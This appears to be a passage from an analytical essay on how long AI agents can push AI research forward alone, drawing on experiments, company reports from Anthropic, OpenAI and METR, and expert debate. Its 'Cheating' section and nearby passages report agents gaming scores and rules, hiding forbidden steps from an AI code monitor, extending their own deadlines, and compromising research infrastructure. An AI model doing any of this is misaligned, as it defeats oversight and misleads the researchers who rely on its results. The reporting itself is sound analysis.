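In the third round the agents concentrated on equations, where the model looked weakest. The internal score jumped, but the competition score hardly moved. When they gave equations less weight, the internal score for equations fell but the competition score did not. The plan for the last round therefore called for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the competition score. The model finished one point behind the best human entry, in eighth place out of roughly 4,000.

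These agents avoided the false progress that Reed warned about, but they had an outside score to compare with their own. People had written rules requiring the coordinating agent to treat the competition score as authoritative and to use the gap between it and the agents' own score as a signal. People had also built and checked the training system that every round started from. The agents noticed a discrepancy they had been instructed to look for, which is easier than discovering unprompted that a trusted measure is wrong.

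Shi and colleagues stress that they ran only one such campaign. Gains shrank from 0.02 to 0.01 a round, and by the second round, random variation between training runs already made small differences in the internal score hard to trust. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the agents were about to stop making progress.

### Twelve weeks, six weeks and five days

The longest run lasted twelve weeks, from August to November 2026, on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents in human-run laboratories produced 936 studies, mainly about AI, and exchanged about 9,500 messages. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Each agent typically led a single study, so the run was made up of many short projects rather than one twelve-week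 project.

The agents covered a similar range of topics to human researchers, but only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of human papers. They concentrated on small models and minor variations on existing tests. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives a smaller gap in novelty scores, with 7.05 out of 10 for the agents and 7.45 for people. Two AI judges gave those scores, and they may not have been good at recognising novelty.

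The agents developed some habits that a lasting research programme would need, such as publicly retracting mistaken claims and reporting failed experiments. But their reviews of one another's manuscripts were unreliable when they read only the text. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) reports that checking important criticisms against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It adds that nobody has fully verified how much people intervened.

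A six-week run on a task other than research shows that agents can keep working for weeks without achieving anything. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes agents that managed a consumer website through 61 cycles and judged their own work. They accepted all 57 cycles that they evaluated, although sign-ups, payments and visits stayed at zero or flat. They even recognised the stagnation, but counted recognising it as a new piece of analysis. When the system began to judge cycles by real outcomes, the agents switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This was a single case without a control group, so it can't prove that the new measure caused the switch.

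A lucky measurement can also hide a lack of progress. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), agents spent five days trying to raise a robot-control model's success rate from a reported 55% to more than 70%. They recorded 63% in round 2, and nothing in the next 24 rounds beat it. But over 1,200 attempts in repeated tests, that same version succeeded only 56.5% of the time. The agents had been trying to beat a lucky result, and they may not have improved the model in those five days.

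### Which failures anyone has cured

The table sorts the failures in these experiments by cause. "More training" covers newer models as well as models trained for the purpose.

| Failure | More training | More time | More copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Helps, but people did the training | Helps with published facts | Not shown |
| Poor choice of direction | Some improvement when repeating known research | Not shown to help | Not shown to help |
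| Errors believed to be results | Not shown | Helps if agents use it to repeat tests | Helps if the copies run the code |
| Gaming the score | Not shown to help | Not shown | Helps partly, if copies act as monitors |
| Loss of context | Not shown | Tends to make it worse | Helps if fresh copies share good notes |

Agents can look up facts they don't know, but missing skills are harder to make up for. In the pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, agents without extended reasoning only skimmed the literature, while agents with it produced reviews that impressed the papers' authors. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares several models on training an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve the best existing solution, so they started from an older one and mostly shortened its training schedule. Claude Fable, a more capable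 model from Anthropic, did improve the best existing solution.

The best score on PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train small language models, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in six months, according to Stash's *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, a summary of conference papers. The versions trained by the companies that made those models score 51.1%. If scores kept rising at the same rate, agents would close the remaining gap in about another year.

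But no agent in these experiments identified a skill it lacked, trained itself in that skill and then went on with its project, which is the step that Nesov's argument depends on. In the closest attempt at self-repair, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study their failed pilots and improve the software around the agents. It made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

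**Poor choice of direction** is the most persistent failure, though training may help. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories, introduces Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters trained to direct research. Faraday gives instructions to GPT-5.5, which by one estimate is almost 200 times as large, and together they do better than GPT-5.5 alone. The tasks come from 100 published papers, so each has a known result. Choosing a question that nobody has answered is a different skill, and training can narrow the range of ideas a model proposes. In a study Stash describes, two stock solutions made up 51 of a model's 128 ideas at the start of reinforcement learning and 119 of 128 by the end.

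Extra time didn't help the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, because the agents left much of their budget unused. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews similar evidence from 2024 and 2025, when agents beat human experts on AI research tasks under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. It also cites findings that teams of agents did worse than their best member and that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people did.

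A short instruction sometimes makes a large difference. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that kept to cautious changes after one bold experiment failed, and concludes that it would have continued to do so without outside prompting. By the definition used for the interval, that agent was stuck, even though a sentence or two of instruction could free it. A second agent might learn to give that instruction, but it would first have to recognise the problem.

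**Errors mistaken for results.** Agents already catch many errors that they would otherwise report as results when they rerun code or consult an outside record. *Infinity Machine* (2026) spent under two hours looking for an open mathematical problem on which it could set a record. A built-in check stopped it from claiming to beat a record of 215 when it had only rediscovered a published result and other agents had already raised the public record to 223. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

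Extra readers who only read the work don't help much, and neither do extra tests that all share one fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research tasks are so hard to judge that both agents and people could miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a false result. None of the experiments in this section tests that case, because someone has to know the right answer to count the errors.

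**Cheating.** Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid forbidden steps from the AI monitor that had to approve their code. At that rate, a programme of 100 independent runs has a 91% chance of including at least one that involves cheating. A long programme therefore depends on detecting cheating, and the 2.4% excludes any that the monitors missed.

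Greater ability hasn't stopped agents from cheating. Claude Fable got the best score on the image-classifier task but also gamed its rules. Stash notes that Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent on PostTrainBench, also cheated the most, with 12 suspected cases in 84 runs. Two examples are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that better models will stop cheating on their own.

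**Loss of context.** Agents forget instructions, and software that condenses a long conversation can confuse them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged their rules on exploration at first but later ignored them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents chose their own topics and worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours without research advice. After their conversations were condensed, three of them mistook an old message for a new one and extended their own deadlines by up to 260 seconds.

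Good record-keeping prevents much of this. Chen and colleagues started a new session for every cycle and gave the agent a file of its past attempts and their scores. Shi and colleagues first had specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, which failed, and then switched to identical agents that carried no memory between rounds. *Epi* (2026) presents a research agent that keeps its code, running jobs and reasons for past decisions across sessions. The paper reports 120 record-setting mathematical results, all on problems with a definite numerical answer or construction. Notes seem to work well when a project amounts to a list of attempts and scores, but they may work less well when the next agent also has to understand why a half-finished idea looked promising.

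### An experiment that would measure the interval

To measure the interval directly, researchers would have to leave successive models alone with the same research problem and see how long each kept making real progress. A workable version might go like this:

1. Choose a problem on which people have already made progress in several steps, and give the agents only what people knew before the later steps.
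2. Supply a fixed amount of computing and leave a group of agents to work for months without human help. Run many such groups.
3. Test every claimed improvement on fresh data, often enough to rule out luck, and record the date of the last one that holds up.
4. When a group has made no progress for a long time, copy its work and give the copy a hint from a human expert.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each new leading model.

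The hint helps identify why progress stopped. If progress resumes, the agents were missing an idea or a skill. If an expert can't get the work moving either, there may be no improvements left to find, or the work may need more computing power. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) makes a similar distinction for an automated training loop. When scores level off, the model may have reached its limit, or the tests may no longer be informative, so the loop changes what it measures before stopping.

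Suppose, as an invented example, that all ten groups using a January model make some progress and halt within a month. Six of ten groups using a June model halt within six months, and none of ten using a December model do. The interval on this problem would then appear to be about 11 months. But with no halts in ten groups, the true chance of halting within six months could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With no halts in thirty groups, that upper limit would fall to about 10%. Neither limit covers halts after six months.

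The 11 months would also reflect how quickly companies and their human staff produced the June and December models. Testing Nesov's mechanism would require letting some groups retrain themselves, which would cost far more. Researchers could save money by using small models, as Anthropic did in an earlier automated-research project with models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. But small models might be too weak to make any progress alone, which would leave no interval to measure.

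Prime Intellect, an AI company, has come closest to the first three steps. It gives many models the same starting point in the NanoGPT speedrun and publishes full records of what they do. The starting method needs 3,290 training steps by the company's own verification, and the latest claimed record needs 2,600, so an agent that stops at 2,900 has missed something that others found. METR (2026) has proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure of how well an agent does on optimisation problems like this one, which could make results comparable across tasks. Both designs give the agent a number to improve, so even an agent that reached 2,600 steps would have shown little about its ability to choose research questions.

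Shadow evaluations test that ability better, and researchers can repeat them whenever they find authors with an unpublished paper. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they plan to run them regularly to learn how fast the present weaknesses disappear. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a way to make the grading less dependent on hindsight, in which researchers suggest follow-up work to their own published papers that nobody has done and specify the criteria for judging it. In both designs, people still choose the direction, and the test ends after one project. To find out whether agents get stuck, researchers would have to let them keep choosing new questions from their own results for as long as the answers held up.

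## What AI companies report about their own automated research

Agents do a large part of the real research at AI companies every day, working alongside people. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this work in September 2026, and METR published a study of Anthropic's internal records in November. AI companies don't let agents choose their own research questions for months on end, and no outside group has done so yet either.

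### How Anthropic grades the work

Epoch AI drew up a list that splits research at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AIs automate it, and called the list a first attempt. Anthropic used the same scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it built by examining Slack messages and other internal records. The definitions and shares below come from Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

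| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to limited help | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, works out what to do, then develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved | none |

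In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades. A model reading Slack can detect that someone gave Claude a task and that Claude returned a result, but it is less likely to detect that the person glanced at a graph, realised the experiment was pointless and changed the request. Missing such changes would make the grades too high. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the grades, because Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

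The zero in the last row is also ambiguous, because AL5 requires an AI to deploy its own solution, and a company might forbid that even if the AI could do it well. In that case, the zero would not be evidence that the interval hadn't begun.

### Why 26% doesn't give a finishing date

If the share of work that Claude leads kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, as it did from 1% to 26%, it would reach 95% about 17 months after August 2026. If it followed an S-shaped curve instead, as benchmark scores often do, it would reach 95% in about seven months. Two data points aren't enough to show which curve is right, and in both cases people would still supervise all the work.

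OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. It sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and found growth in all of them between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This comparison counts tokens, which understates planning because a one-sentence decision can commit a month of computing power. But if AIs can't make such decisions at all, research that is 99% automated could still stop without people.

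The share of tasks led by AIs can rise even if AIs take over none of the work that people used to do. Suppose a company completes 100 tasks a month, all led by people, and then adds 35 small AI-led experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AIs now lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, and people still lead the original 100. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, so Anthropic has probably added a good deal of work like this. How much that raised the index depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks.

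### How often people step in at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

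These two goals are 18 months apart, but that isn't OpenAI's estimate of the interval. The intern needs direction, so it probably falls short of adequacy. The researcher would still work under human supervision and might arrive shortly before adequacy, shortly after it, or well into the interval. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the first goal.

The intervention rate, which shows how often humans stepped in, is more useful. It is the most direct measure of agents getting stuck that any company has published. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review tasks that researchers had given to agents and whose outcomes it could establish. Over six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention.

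This figure is an imperfect measure of how much agents depend on people, though. When researchers interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds, or because they don't want to wait for it to fix its own mistakes, the agent looks more dependent than it is. The figure also leaves out tasks that failed even with help and work that nobody thought worth delegating, which makes agents look less dependent. Changes over time are even harder to interpret. People hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which could keep the rate level while ability rises. They also have less attention to spare for each agent. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, and someone watching four agents at once can't interrupt each of them as often.

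Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, takes OpenAI's data as a sign that autonomous research isn't close. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he points out that agents succeeded without intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He argues that an AI doing research alone would have to string together a great many such tasks over weeks or months.

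If a six-hour task were 24 independent quarter-hour tasks, each with an 86% chance of success, agents would finish only about 3% of six-hour tasks unaided. The actual rate may be higher, because agents may fix many of their mistakes before a long task is over, and short tasks may often fail for reasons that don't become more likely as tasks get longer, such as a badly worded request.

OpenAI found that its agents generally became more successful between January and July. But as Naam reads the results, the length of task the agents completed unaided 80% of the time was about the same in July as over the whole seven months. The results show no sign of a sudden end to human intervention.

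The best evidence that agents can help one another when stuck is that OpenAI's researchers seem to ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that the questions moved to. Researchers apparently now ask an agent instead. If agents can get a researcher past a broken experiment, they can presumably do the same for another agent. OpenAI offers no comparable evidence that agents can rescue projects that stall because the idea was poor.

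### How much faster the research is going

In September, Anthropic reported that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way. METR reached a higher estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's staff, training data and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

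METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that number very uncertain. If the guess is right, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without the extra AI help, and it rose to 1.9 times with it. The extra help therefore sped up research by a factor of about 1.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a factor of 5 at the start of their first gap. At a steady 1.6, the work in that gap, which would take humans alone four years, would take two and a half years.

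The pace may well keep rising. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but its researchers weren't confident in that conclusion, having changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the study. Successive estimates of the acceleration also rose quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR, all within about six weeks. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so the estimates don't show that research sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

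Those unreleased models explain some of the disagreement with Naam, who saw no acceleration in public data. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise didn't change. The internal results make that argument much harder to sustain, but the public can't examine them. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

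METR says 1.9 might be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AIs tend to do best, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Allowing for these doubts, METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

Anthropic's staff believe they have sped up far more than this. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even a real twelvefold gain for each person wouldn't necessarily speed up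 the company twelvefold, because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment or running experiments that matter less.

The acceleration nevertheless surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. If forecasters underestimate today's speed-up, they may also underestimate the speed-ups at later stages, which would make their forecast durations too long.

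None of this shows that AIs can advance the research alone. METR heard that research at Anthropic moves forward mainly because people have AI assistance, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In the notation used for Cotra's milestones, METR measured a rise in *B*, the pace of people and AIs together, but *A*, the pace of AIs alone, could still be zero.

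According to the report, three unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, roughly a month or two apart. This spacing is relevant to how quickly AIs might retrain themselves. Nesov's argument involves several rounds of training, and ten rounds would take 15 months at one every month and a half, or two and a half years at one every three months. But training runs can overlap, and nobody has said that each of these models did much to build the next.

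### Whether more agents bring more friction

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects AIs to become central to AI research without setting off a runaway process. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a loop in which AIs keep building AIs, each round makes the next one stronger, and nothing is lost. He thinks the losses will grow because the more agents and computing power a company applies to a problem, the more its agents repeat one another.

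Lambert's first source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best human researchers make many ideas work together. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training a leading model lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He remembers the excitement about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

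The second is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He expects the final limits to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take.

Anthropic has some 30,000 agents at work, but its progress has not quite doubled. Part of the reason is that people have to check the output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. If AIs did a quarter of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.33 times as fast.

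But several of these frictions come from having people in the process. If AIs can review code and invent tasks, it no longer matters that people are slow to review code or can't invent 400 tasks a day. Lambert answers that AIs managing other AIs will soon face the same problem. That is plausible for copies that think alike, but he gives no measurements. His third friction, arguments within a company over who gets computing power, affects how fast automated research could go and how much authority it would have, but it wouldn't leave AIs unable to solve a problem.

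*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the company's own records. It argues that AIs can increasingly do most of the work that advances the frontier. Even if Claude never developed good research judgement, people could concentrate on the small fraction of work that sets the direction, and each of them would steer far more research than before. Anthropic thinks this is enough for progress to compound. The Decoder reports that the company considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. Anthropic thinks it is heading for a future in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more.

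That future would be spectacular, but it could happen entirely before the interval begins, since the research might still depend on people to set its direction. Lambert and Anthropic disagree mostly about how fast people and AIs can make progress together. The small fraction of the work that people keep matters most for the interval, and Anthropic's argument assumes that they might keep it permanently.

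Lambert does address that fraction. He expects AIs to become excellent at steady improvement but doubts that this will produce the new paradigms needed for something like learning on the job. Dwarkesh Patel used to share much of that doubt, but by late 2026 he was arguing that AI research resembles mathematics (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In three years, AIs went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Patel thinks persistence and many overlooked easy gains will soon bring a similar advance in AI research.

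Mathematics is a good precedent for how suddenly an ability can appear, but a poorer one for judgement, because a proof is either right or wrong and a checker can often tell which within minutes. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom the same article cites, find that each step of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would slow automated researchers but would not necessarily stop them.

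### What the pauses did to the calendar

Companies can also stop research that their AIs could have continued. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Until 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on its most capable class of models, Astra, went into testing the new safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities.

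These were delays in calendar time. The agents hadn't run out of ideas or met a problem they couldn't solve, so an estimate of the interval should leave the delays out if it is meant to measure what AI systems can do. A government planning its response would want them included.

Subtracting the weeks of a pause from a transition's calendar length can understate its technical duration, because other research continues during the pause. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, but other models got 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A transition that takes eight calendar months, including two under restrictions, has a technical duration of six months if research stops completely during those two, seven if it runs at half speed, and eight if it doesn't slow.

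Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for leading companies to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. With a slowdown, a transition that is technically possible in months could take years.

A pause could also change the technical duration, because chip factories would keep running. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 1.8 times as large after a six-month pause just before the interval. Companies could then run more experiments at once, which might shorten the interval.
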